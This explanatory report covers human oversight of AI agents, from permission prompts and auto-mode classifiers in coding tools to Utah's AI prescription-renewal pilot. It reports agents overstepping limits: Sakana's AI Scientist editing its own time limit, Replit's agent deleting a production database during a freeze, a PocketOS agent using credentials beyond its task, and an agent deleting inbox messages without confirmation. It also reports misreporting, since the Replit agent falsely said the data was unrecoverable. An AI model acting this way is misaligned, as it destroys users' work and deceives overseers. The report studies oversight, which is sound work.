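# Oversight of AI agents in jobs, science and the military

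## AI agents and what it takes to supervise them

An AI agent is an AI system that receives a goal, plans its own steps towards it and carries them out through software tools or machines. A chatbot answers a question and leaves the next step to a person, while an agent can go on to send an email, change a file or place an order. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), a study of European law, defines agents as systems that act independently towards complex goals "with only limited human oversight".

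Most current agents combine a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, with an action layer. The model interprets the goal and writes a plan, and the action layer executes it by operating a browser, running code, querying a database or calling an outside service. The results go back to the model, which may revise the plan. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a primer for the research institute Data & Society, draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory. It points out that the user of such a system hands over both action, the performance of the task, and discretion, the judgement about how to perform it.

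An experiment with a vending machine shows the difference between delegated actions and discretion. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office vending machine, with instructions to stock what employees wanted, set prices, manage the inventory and make a profit. Ordering drinks and changing prices were delegated actions, but Claude also had discretion over which drinks to order, what to charge and whether to grant discounts, and it lost money through these discretionary decisions. Gardhouse and colleagues recount that Claude found suppliers for specialty drinks but repeatedly sold novelty metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked. A later version, with a second AI agent as "CEO", did much better in Anthropic's offices, but those results did not predict how the same system would perform at the Wall Street Journal, where it lost more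 than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish.

Passi and Singh use the term "goal-plan-execution gap" for the difference between what a user asks for and what an agent does. Their example is the AI Scientist, a system for automating research that the company Sakana AI introduced in 2024. When experiments ran past its testers' time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster, as the testers wanted. Anyone who looked only at the finished result would have missed the attempt.

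### Four conditions and a fifth question

Oversight here means supervising an agent so that someone notices its failures, stops or corrects them, and answers for them. Passi and Singh set four conditions for doing this effectively:

- Knowledge. The supervisor understands what the agent can and cannot do, and how it tends to fail.
- Observation. The supervisor can see and interpret the intermediate steps, assumptions and tool use as well as the final output.
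- Control. The supervisor can limit the agent's tools and data, require approval for certain actions and forbid others.
- Timely intervention. The supervisor can pause, redirect, undo or shut down the work before errors compound.

The last condition depends on the other three, since a pause button doesn't help someone who cannot tell what the agent has done. Yet the builders of the systems Passi and Singh observed put most of their effort into intervention and some into control, and neglected knowledge and observation. This is partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of an agent's work.

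A complete log does not give users a usable account of what AI agents did. Passi and Singh cite a test in which researchers asked Magentic-One, a team of five cooperating agents, which two birthplaces of US presidents lie farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words, so a user checking their reasoning would have had to read as much text as a research paper contains.

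The four conditions come from fieldwork and earlier scholarship, and they rest more on argument than on measurement. They also overlap, because a supervisor gains knowledge largely by observing. They help distinguish failures that look alike from outside, such as a person who had a stop button but couldn't see the work and a person who saw the problem but had no authority to act.

An organisation can meet all four conditions and still have nobody with a duty to investigate a failure or repair the harm. It can also name a responsible person and give that person none of the four. The cases in the following sections are assessed on the four conditions and on who is accountable after a failure.

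*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how a human operator can be blamed for a failure despite having had little control over the automated system. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which protects the driver, but a moral crumple zone protects the technology's reputation at the expense of the nearest operator.

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water in the steam generator tank, so the operators inferred the level from another tank. That tank stayed full throughout, so they shut off pumps that should have kept running. Within two weeks a front-page headline blamed the accident mainly on human error. Another case is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Its software misclassified the pedestrian, and Uber's self-driving mode had disabled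 the manufacturer's automatic braking. In the days after the crash, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges.

The plant's staff did override a safety system and the driver had glanced down, and Elish does not claim that these operators did nothing wrong. Operators are also not always the ones blamed. After the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the press blamed the computer. Those accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. Elish concludes that moral crumple zones form most readily in the first days after a well-publicised accident. A few selected cases cannot show how common the pattern is, but they do give a reason to ask who had real control before asking who was on duty.

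### In the loop, on the loop, and not paying attention

The usual answer to worries about AI agents is to keep a "human in the loop". *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces the phrase to several older fields that gave the human different jobs. The human was there to prevent harm in aviation, to authorise consequential actions in work on autonomous weapons, and to provide feedback that a model could learn from in machine learning. The user of an AI agent may now be doing all three at once, while also trying to get their own work done.

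The debate on weapons produced the sharpest definitions. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), written with a Harvard Law School clinic, called a robot an in-the-loop weapon if it could select targets and deliver force only on a human command. An on-the-loop weapon could do both by itself while an operator watched and could override it. Five months later, Human Rights Watch's *Review of US Policy on Killer Robots* (2013) matched the on-the-loop weapon to what a Pentagon directive called a "human-supervised autonomous weapon system". The terms have since spread to automation of every kind. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026), a law article on the US Department of Defense, uses "on the loop" to mean human oversight of any otherwise automated process. For AI agents, a human in the loop must approve an action before it happens, while a human on the loop watches the agent act by itself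 and can step in.

Both terms describe a person's position in relation to the system, but not what that person can see or do. Human Rights Watch recognized this problem in 2012 and counted a weapon as fully autonomous if supervision was so limited that the person on the loop made no practical difference.

Even a well-placed supervisor may accept a machine's output without checking it enough. This tendency is called automation bias, a term that comes from research on airline cockpits in the 1990s. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, tested professional pilots in simulated flights and defined the bias by two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the machine didn't warn of it. In a commission error, a person follows the machine's wrong instruction without checking it against other information, or despite information that contradicts it.

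*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students flew simulated flights containing 100 events that called for a response. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The experimenters told these students that the aid was fallible and that the instruments were always right. On six events the aid stayed silent, and students with the aid missed 2.44 of these on average, compared with 0.18 for students who had never had one. On six other events the aid gave advice that the instruments contradicted. The students followed this advice 3.92 times on average, and only one student never followed it.

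The aided students still did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68 for the unaided, so taking the machine away would have caused more errors than it prevented. They also underrated the aid, guessing that it caught about 81% of events when it caught 94%. Distrust alone does not seem to make people check a machine. These were undergraduates doing a simple task, and a specialist with a career at stake may well do better, but the pattern raises doubts about any scheme that relies on a person to catch exactly the cases the machine gets wrong.

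Oversight may get worse the longer people use an agent. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an irony of automation. The more a system does, the more its operator's skills and awareness fade, so the operator is least prepared when needed. Mitchell and colleagues argue that AI agents have the same effect on the people who oversee them. They rely mostly on studies of chatbots and other automation, and describe the evidence on agents themselves as early.

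### How errors add up over a long task

How much there is to catch depends on the length of the task. Suppose that an agent gets each step right with probability p, that a task has N steps, and that a mistake at one step has no bearing on any other. The chance of finishing without a single error is then p multiplied by itself N times, or p^N. For an agent that is right 99% of the time on a task of 100 steps:

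0.99^100 ≈ 0.37

If errors at each step are independent, an agent that is right 99% of the time at each step completes a 100-step task without error about 37% of the time. The chance falls below one half at 69 steps and to about 13% at 200 steps. To complete 100 steps without error nine times in ten, an agent must be right about 99.9% of the time at each step.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, explored a similar model, in which an agent has a constant risk of failing for each minute the task would take a human. Doubling the length of a task then squares the chance of success, so 50% becomes 25%. Ord offered the constant risk as an approximation.

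Real steps are not independent, which can help the agent. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026), a test from the software company Postman, gave 19 models chains of up to 20 linked subtasks in simulated business software. Multiplying the success rates on the separate subtasks predicted that the models would complete 41% of the longest chains. They completed 74%, excluding two groups of tasks that every model failed at many lengths. Part of this gap arose because the grading did not check every intermediate step. The rest is probably because a model that succeeds at the early part of a job tends to succeed at the later part too.

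Errors can also lead to more errors. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, cite an older coding agent whose edits to a program eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. Harder problems may explain some of that drop, since they cause both the first failure and the next.

The formula's largest omission is self-correction. It counts a run as lost at the first mistake, but an agent that notices and repairs the mistake can still finish the job. Wang and colleagues illustrate the effect with a model that uses hypothetical numbers. At each step, an agent has a 3% chance of slipping into error and, once in error, a 5% chance of failing beyond repair. Its chance of avoiding such a failure for 100 steps is about one in ten if it never recovers from errors, and about six in ten if it has a 25% chance of recovering at each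 step.

Kwa and colleagues (2025) found in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* that newer models were markedly better at adapting to their mistakes than older ones, which tended to repeat the action that had failed. Small models are still weak at this. In a preliminary experiment for *ReflectPO* (2026), a method for training agents to recover from mistakes, a model with eight billion parameters repaired only about 19% of its faulty steps. The strongest models are far larger, so this figure doesn't show how well they recover.

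Wang and colleagues also examined 95 failed runs of agent teams, using an AI model to annotate them. The error typically entered about a fifth of the way through. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. Because every run had failed, the study cannot show how often agents catch their own mistakes and go on to succeed. It does suggest that a supervisor who waits for the final output will often step in long after the error would have been easy to correct.

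### What checking costs

The same arithmetic shows how much a human reviewer could help. If a person checks every step of the agent that is right 99% of the time and catches nine errors in ten, the chance of finishing 100 steps with no uncorrected errors rises from 37% to about 90%. If the person has grown tired of approving things and catches only half the errors, it rises to about 61%. At one minute per step, checking all 100 steps takes an hour and forty minutes in either case, and for many tasks the person could have done the work in that time.

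Passi and Singh describe the trade-off similarly. An agent is valuable because it works with some autonomy, so a user who must review every action loses much of that value, but one who sees or controls too little isn't really supervising it. Both concerns are reasonable. Skitka's students were better off with an imperfect aid than without one, and an organisation that insists on checking everything may get careless checks. Better agents strengthen the case for fewer checks, but Passi and Singh warn that they can be harder to oversee, because people grow complacent when failures are rare.

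One compromise is to check only the steps that matter, but someone has to identify those steps in advance. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed the account it was using to "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and waited for a reply through 81 further turns. Only two of its 98 actions, the renaming and the misdirected message, changed anything outside the agent. A reviewer who had seen just those two could have saved the run. But somebody would have had to foresee that asking where to find code might lead the agent to change a user account, and either block such changes or require approval for them. Mitchell and colleagues doubt that anyone can list all the ways a flexible agent may go wrong before it is put to work. Much of the disagreement over how closely to supervise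 agents depends on how much people can foresee.

The ten cases below date from 2025 and 2026. They come from jobs, science and the military, and include laws, technical proposals, deployments, audits and incidents. Each has a public record detailed enough to examine who was supposed to supervise, what that person or body could see and stop, and who was accountable when something went wrong. Selecting cases by their public record favours failures over successes and open organisations over secretive ones, because they leave more documents. The cases can therefore show how oversight fails, but not how often.

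## Coding and office agents: approving actions one by one

Coding agents have the fullest public record, because agents do more work in software than in any other field. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) sampled 998,481 tool calls (single actions, such as running a command or sending a message) that customers' agents had made through the company's public programming interface. Nearly half were for software engineering. Business intelligence, customer service, sales, finance and e-commerce each made up a few percent at most. The sample covers one company's models and gives extra weight to coding, since a coding job takes many small calls.

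The same tools now do office work. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reads files, runs commands and connects to other services, so a lawyer can use it to build a script that flags missing clauses in a folder of contracts. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. The share of sessions spent on data analysis or written documents rose from about 10% to 20% over that period. Software workers were the largest group among users whose occupation a model could infer, followed by people in business and finance. Management, sales and legal occupations grew fastest outside software.

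People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do in these sessions, but only about 20% of those about how to do it. Each instruction led to around ten actions on average, and sometimes more than 100. A supervisor would therefore mostly be checking things they didn't choose.

Failures in office work are harder to document. GMU CARE's *Agentic AI* (2026), a policy brief from George Mason University, lists agents in patient intake, benefits checks, legal drafting and finance. Its main text attributes the exposure of 483,126 patients' data to an agent, but an endnote traces the breach to a misconfigured database at a company that sells such agents. The brief also cites a survey in which 82% of US companies using agents had seen them act unexpectedly, which could mean anything from a wrong decision to a security breach. Gravitee, the firm behind the survey, sells software for managing agents.

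### How a permission prompt works

The standard form of oversight for these agents is the permission prompt, which puts a human in the loop for individual actions. It works in five steps:

1. The model proposes a tool call, for example a command that deletes a folder.
2. The program that runs the agent compares the call with a list of rules, which allow some actions, forbid others and require approval for the rest.
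3. If the call needs approval, the program pauses and shows it to the user.
4. The user approves it once, approves all similar calls for the session or longer, or refuses.
5. After an approval, the program executes the call and returns the result to the model. After a refusal, the model usually looks for another way to reach the goal.

The surrounding program enforces the pause, which makes it more reliable than an instruction the model might not follow. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from the researcher's real inbox without asking and did not stop when told to.

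A prompt is only as useful as what it shows. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in commercial products display a raw command on a single line. The command "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 reports of agents mishandling files, found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the user had approved a prompt that did not explain its effect on the files. (A few reports fell into both groups.)

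An agent can also stay within its permissions and still do more than the user asked. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described agents doing this inside folders they had been given access to. Permission to edit files in a folder applies to every file there, even when only one needs fixing.

### Approval fatigue and automatic approval

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* defines approval fatigue as the point where people stop paying close attention to what they approve. One way to avoid it was to run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can act freely but do little damage. Sandboxing cut the number of approval prompts by 84%, by Anthropic's count, but someone has to configure the sandbox for each new capability. The other way was to switch off all the checks, and many users did. Anthropic disclosed in *Auto mode is now the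 default in Claude Code* (2026) that a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed.

The same post reports that users approved 97% of individual prompts. That figure alone doesn't prove fatigue, because most prompts concern harmless commands that a careful reviewer would also approve. The same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, which is stronger evidence of fatigue.

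Anthropic also measured attention directly by hiring 1,053 professional testers for what they thought was a coding study. Partway through each session, the prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers had none of their own work at risk, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been the fastest clickers, so both figures could understate how carefully people guard their own projects. Even so, a reviewer would have to be several times as attentive as these testers to catch most of the dangerous commands.

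Anthropic's auto mode replaces manual approval prompts with an automated classifier that examines each tool call and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. Other calls go ahead without a pause. After a block, Claude tries a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the program returns to manual prompts. The classifier stopped 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans from August 14, 2026. In October it announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps, bringing office workers a form of oversight it had developed for programmers.

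Anthropic has a commercial interest in longer uninterrupted sessions, and the evidence for auto mode comes from its own tests and from outside firms it engaged. It still recommends that a person review high-stakes changes to live systems. Yan's experiment provides less one-sided evidence. In the experiment, 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Some participants approved each action, some relied on an automated reviewer, and some set standing rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data.

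The standing rules gave the weakest protection, blocking about 40% of the overreaching actions, compared with roughly 54% for the automated reviewer and 60% for approval one by one. Participants had set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask me", so they still made most decisions themselves, and they approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went through.

People who approved every action did far better here than Anthropic's testers, but they faced only 18 prompts, written in plain language, and more than a third of the actions were out of bounds. A programmer may see hundreds of prompts a day, with hardly any bad ones. Approving actions one by one seems to work tolerably when requests are few, readable and often ones that should be refused, but people seldom use coding agents under those conditions.

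### How supervision changes with experience

Anthropic's February study shows what users do when nobody assigns them a method. The researchers analysed the sample of tool calls and also whole Claude Code sessions. Claude classified the content of the sessions so that no employee had to read private work. The researchers measured turns, which run from the user's instruction until the agent stops.

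The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. New users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions.

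Anthropic's explanation is that people supervise agents differently as they gain experience. Beginners approve each action, so they have little reason to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong, moving from "in the loop" to "on the loop". The company concludes that requiring a person to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer.

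Across the wider sample of customers' agents, 73% of tool calls appeared to have a human involved in some way, and 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The 73% is an upper limit, because Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. Human involvement was lower for complex work (67% of calls) than for the simplest tasks (87%).

### Does supervising agents weaken the supervisor?

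Mitchell and colleagues see the same shift as a loss. Besides the fading of skills that Bainbridge described, they point out that the agent produces plans, tool calls and messages faster than anyone can read them, so the user falls back on quick judgements. Each quick approval leaves the user understanding less about the current state of the work, which makes the next request harder to judge.

They also describe a possible feedback loop in training. Developers commonly use human feedback to improve their models. If a tired user's approval counts as a success, training may favour confident, easily skimmed summaries that discourage checking.

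Some of their evidence comes from chatbots. In one experiment, people who wrote essays with a language model showed reduced connectivity between brain regions. In a study of real conversations with Claude, people gave good ratings to exchanges that had left their beliefs or actions less in line with reality. The evidence closest to coding agents comes from *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026), which is based on interviews with 17 experienced developers. The developers used shortcuts, such as treating passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. Twelve of the 17 worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers.

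None of these studies measured the same people's ability to supervise an agent before and after months of use. Anthropic's testers got worse within a session, which fits the claim about fatigue, but fatigue, unlike lost skill, passes with rest. Mitchell and colleagues therefore have a good case that current prompts wear people out, but a weaker one that supervising agents does lasting damage.

Mitchell and colleagues propose remedies for both problems. An employer could plant known errors in an agent's work to see whether reviewers notice, rotate people between tasks, and have them regularly do the job without AI. They also recommend keeping reviewers separate from anyone who benefits when the work is approved. They acknowledge that some of these measures amount to surveillance of employees.

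Several studies support the reply that experienced users have found something better than approval prompts. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025), based on 13 field observations and a survey of 99 developers, found that experienced developers planned the work, supervised it actively and gave agents only a few tasks at a time. The developers studied by Dhanorkar and colleagues restricted the agent before it started, agreed a plan with it, watched it run and reviewed the result. In *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026), developers put most of their supervisory effort into the plan. Anthropic's data show a high rejection rate for plans, which suggests that users really do review them.

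But coding agents often depart from the plans they are told to follow, according to an analysis of 16,991 runs cited in *Waypoint* (2026).

The interruption figures are also weaker evidence of effective oversight than they seem. In Anthropic's breakdown of why people interrupt, 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and others because users had enough help already or wanted to take the next step themselves. If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons as everyone else, they supply missing context or a correction in about 3% of turns (0.09 × 0.32 ≈ 0.03). Nobody knows how many turns needed a correction. Anthropic notes that experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks.

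Watching also takes time and attention that users may prefer to spend elsewhere. An engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes running three or four sessions in parallel and checking in when needed, but returning to individual review for work that affects other teams. Someone checking in on parallel sessions this way can correct an agent that has drifted off task for ten minutes, but has little chance of stopping a single destructive command.

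The best available comparison of outcomes is between manual approval and auto mode, which uses the classifier. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is some evidence that automated checks work better than approvals by tired users. It doesn't show that a person who watches the agent and interrupts it would do as well without the classifier.

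### The Replit deletion

In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was using Replit's coding agent to build an application for SaaStr, a community he founded for software businesses. He was "vibe coding", which means describing the software in ordinary language and leaving the code to the agent. After nine days and more than 100 hours of work, the agent deleted the production database, which held the application's live data. By SaaStr's count, the database contained 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles.

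Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nothing may change, and had repeated the instruction eleven times in capital letters. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent had also been told not to proceed without human approval. But the freeze existed only as text in the conversation, so the agent could still change the database. When some queries came back empty, it ran destructive commands. The agent later said it had panicked, but a model's account of its own motives doesn't establish what caused the action.

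The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that the data could not be restored. He recovered it by hand, so the damage was smaller than the headlines suggested. Heise's *Artificial intelligence* reports that the deleted data was real but belonged to a demonstration app, and that Lemkin lost about 100 hours of work.

Control was the first of the four conditions for oversight to fail. Lemkin could give orders but had no switch to enforce them, and SaaStr says a true freeze was impossible on Replit's platform. Knowledge was also missing, because SaaStr had not realised that its preview and live application used the same database. Nobody had a chance to intervene before the deletion, and the agent's false report nearly prevented the repair.

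Responsibility was clearer than in many such cases. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly called the deletion "unacceptable" and, according to NDTV, promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation. Within days Replit began separating development databases from production databases. It also announced better recovery tools and a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything.

Replit's current documentation describes a much stricter arrangement. The agent works on a development database. It cannot modify the production database and can read only a copy of it. Changes to the production database's structure wait until the user publishes a new version. Replit then flags any change that could remove data, offers a test on a copy and applies the changes only after the user approves. The user can still approve a harmful change, but the request comes at a predictable moment and includes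 an explanation of the risk.

In April 2026 a coding agent running on Claude deleted the live database of PocketOS, a company that makes rental management software. The deletion took nine seconds, so a user watching the screen would have had only that long to understand the command and stop it. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that the hosting service let a single call erase a storage volume without confirmation. The agent had found credentials that gave it access well beyond its task. The backups were on the same volume, and PocketOS had to rebuild what it could by hand.

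### Catching five harmful actions in a thousand

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as limited and considers which actions a person should review. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions a day and five are harmful. The number caught is the number of harmful actions that a person reviews, multiplied by the chance of recognising each one.

The calculation below uses the detection rates of Anthropic's testers for skimming and allows five seconds per action. For careful review, it assumes a 90% detection rate and two minutes per action. The share of irreversible actions comes from Anthropic's February study and works out to eight such actions a day. The calculation assumes that two of the five harmful actions are among those eight.

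| Method | Actions reviewed | Detection rate | Harmful actions caught per day | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skim everything | 1,000 | 13.6% | 0.68 | 83 minutes |
| Skim everything while tired | 1,000 | 5% | 0.25 | 83 minutes |
| Review a random 5% carefully | 50 | 90% | 0.23 | 100 minutes |
| Review only irreversible actions carefully | 8 | 90% | 1.8 | 16 minutes |

Reviewing only the irreversible actions catches the most harmful actions in the least time, and this result doesn't depend heavily on the assumption that two of the five harmful actions are irreversible. If only one were, this method would still catch 0.9 a day, more than skimming everything, though it would catch nothing if none were. It also requires software that recognises irreversible actions and holds them until someone has reviewed them. At PocketOS, the deletion went through without any such check.

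Random sampling is a poor way to block harmful actions, since it would catch none on about four days in five. It is more useful for measurement. Over 20 working days, the reviewer would examine 1,000 actions and find four or five harmful ones, enough to learn that the agent has a problem and roughly how large it is. Unlike a review of irreversible actions, a random sample can also reveal kinds of harm that nobody expected.

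An automated check with the 89% success rate from Anthropic's experiment would catch, on average, 4.45 of the five. But the commands in that experiment were plainly dangerous, and a classifier may do worse on an action that is harmful only because the user never asked for it. The label "reversible" can also mislead, because someone can correct a wrong figure in a spreadsheet in seconds, but only if they notice it before a colleague pays the invoice. Programmers can run tests to find many such errors. In law or finance, as Anthropic's researchers point out, checking an agent's work may take considerable effort, so a method of supervision that suits coding may not suit the offices where agents are now spreading.

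## Prescription renewals by AI in Utah

Under licensing law, only a licensed professional may issue or renew a prescription, and a professional who makes a bad decision can face a malpractice claim or lose their licence. In January 2026 Utah announced a pilot in which an AI agent from the health technology company Doctronic does part of this work. The agent questions patients who need more of a drug they already take, decides whether a renewal is appropriate and sends approved renewals to a pharmacy. The Utah Department of Commerce, in *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026), called this the first state-approved program in the country to let an AI system legally take part in such decisions.

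Doctors approve every renewal in the first phase and are meant to reduce their review in stages until they check only a sample. The pilot was still in the first phase according to the latest published accounts. So far, the case is mostly about how a regulator decides when to withdraw supervision and what it must use in place of a licence.

### A temporary waiver of the rules

Utah's legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 and allowed it to make "regulatory mitigation" agreements. Each agreement sets a rule aside for one company and one product for a limited time, so the state can learn whether the rule should change. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the agency that enforces the rule must also sign. For Doctronic, that agency was the Division of Professional Licensing.

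The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) is a 12-month contract that the parties signed in October 2025, despite the word "draft" in its title. It allows Doctronic's AI to authorise prescription renewals, and the licensing division will not pursue this as unlawful conduct, the category that covers practising without a licence. The AI must follow most of the rules for telehealth providers, but it doesn't have to keep medical records for its patients. The division also agreed not to discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal, as long as the doctor relied on the AI and had no direct contact with the patient.

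The AI office can end the agreement at any time and for any reason. Federal law still applies in full, and patients can still sue.

### Which drugs, and what the patient has to answer

The agreement lists 192 drugs, including contraceptives and common treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes, depression and asthma. The AI may renew them for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it may not start a new drug or change a dose. After a limited number of renewals, the patient must see a clinician in person or by video.

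The list leaves out controlled substances (drugs under special legal limits because people may abuse them), injections and short courses of antibiotics. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), dated 6 May, adds that it also leaves out drugs requiring routine laboratory monitoring. But the list included the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, and the same memo proposes that patients on either drug have current laboratory results on file before a renewal. The list also included the blood pressure drug chlorthalidone, and the memo proposes that patients on it have a recent blood test. The AI office has since removed two other drugs from the list: flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, and butalbital, an ingredient in some headache pills.

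A renewal goes through these steps:

1. The patient confirms being in Utah, uploads an ID and a selfie, and pays a fee, which Healthesystems' *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Pilot* (2026) put at $4.
2. The patient photographs the pill bottle or an old label, and the AI matches the name and reads the drug and dose.
3. The system checks Surescripts, a national record of dispensed prescriptions. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, a doctor takes over.
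4. The AI asks what condition the drug treats, whether it is working, and about side effects, allergies, other medicines and supplements, recent illnesses, laboratory tests and symptoms.
5. The AI either authorises the renewal or refers the case to a doctor.

The AI must refer a case that falls outside its guidelines, contains conflicting information or suggests a complication, but it can only do so if it detects the problem. Even if it doesn't, a patient can ask for a doctor at any point, and a pharmacist, who can see that the renewal came from an AI, can send it to a Doctronic doctor. The pharmacist may also have information the AI lacks. A source quoted in Drug Topics (2026), a trade magazine, pointed out that a pharmacist can measure the blood pressure of someone renewing lisinopril, a blood pressure drug, which Doctronic's system can't do.

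### From every renewal to a sample

The 2025 agreement sets out three phases:

| Phase | Patients | What doctors review | What the review can still prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy | The renewal itself |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards | Further doses, if someone reaches the patient in time |
| 3 | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month | Repeats of an error that turns up in the sample |

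Phase one puts a human in the loop. In phases two and three, no person has to watch a renewal as it happens, so describing a human as "on the loop" would overstate the oversight. Doctronic's own software monitors the conversations and raises alerts.

The AI office later tightened the first threshold. Each group of medications now moves to phase two separately, after pharmacies have filled 250 prescriptions in that group and the office has given its approval. Under the old rule, blood pressure pills could have made up most of the prescriptions counted, and antidepressants could have advanced with hardly any review by doctors. The office's FAQ does not define the groups. The drug list has nine classes, and if those are the groups, doctors would review at least 2,250 prescriptions before the whole list reached phase two.

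A batch of 250 can expose common mistakes but not rare ones. If a harmful error occurs in a share r of renewals, independently each time, the chance that 250 renewals contain none is:

(1 − r)^250

If an error affects one renewal in 200, the chance that a batch contains no such errors is about 29%. A clean batch rules out only error rates above about 1.2%, at 95% confidence. Another 1,000 clean renewals in phase two would lower that limit to about 0.24%. These figures assume the doctors recognise every error they see.

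In phase three, at least nine in ten individual errors would fall outside the sample. A patient with a 30-day supply might also finish it before the monthly review.

The agreement lists performance measures, such as how often doctors agree with the AI, but sets no score that Doctronic must reach. Utah did set thresholds for a later pilot, in which Nolla Health's AI may issue first prescriptions for acne. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) reports that two doctors must independently approve each prescription for the first 100 patients. Moving past that stage requires 95% agreement with doctors, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state.

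### The first five months

When the pilot began, Deseret News (2026) reported Doctronic's claim that its system matches doctors' treatment plans 99% of the time. The figure comes from a study of 500 urgent-care telehealth visits, and Doctronic's two founders are among its authors. Urgent care deals largely with new complaints, so the study has little bearing on whether someone should stay on a drug for another three months.

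The first results from the pilot itself came out in May 2026. Doctronic's own physicians supplied the data, and the AI office has started an independent review. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes the sample as small and gives the results in percentages. For every 100 requests, they work out roughly as follows:

- The AI recommended renewal in 72. The first doctor agreed in about 66 of these and asked for more information in the rest.
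- A second doctor then looked at the queried cases. That left about two that neither doctor found appropriate.
- The AI declined to renew in the other 28. Doctors thought it was right in about 19 of these and too cautious in about nine.

Doctronic's headline figure is that 97% of the recommended renewals were endorsed by at least one doctor. This is a generous way to count, because a second doctor reviewed only the renewals that the first had questioned. The doctors also judged each case on the information the AI had gathered, so if the AI failed to ask about a symptom, they probably would not have known about it. Their endorsements are therefore weak evidence that the AI asked good questions.

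Adam Oskowitz, a physician and co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more of the cases where it was too cautious. That might help patients, but the existing agreement rates would then describe an earlier version of the system. Repeating at least part of the phase-one review after such a change would make sense.

About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy published a status update on its page for the pilot, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic had rated the risk from its disagreements with doctors as ranging from none to "minor-to-moderate". Outside security testers had found that the system might be vulnerable to deliberate misuse, but the office judged that the safeguards made harm to ordinary patients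 unlikely. It also said it did not yet have robust evidence of any benefit.

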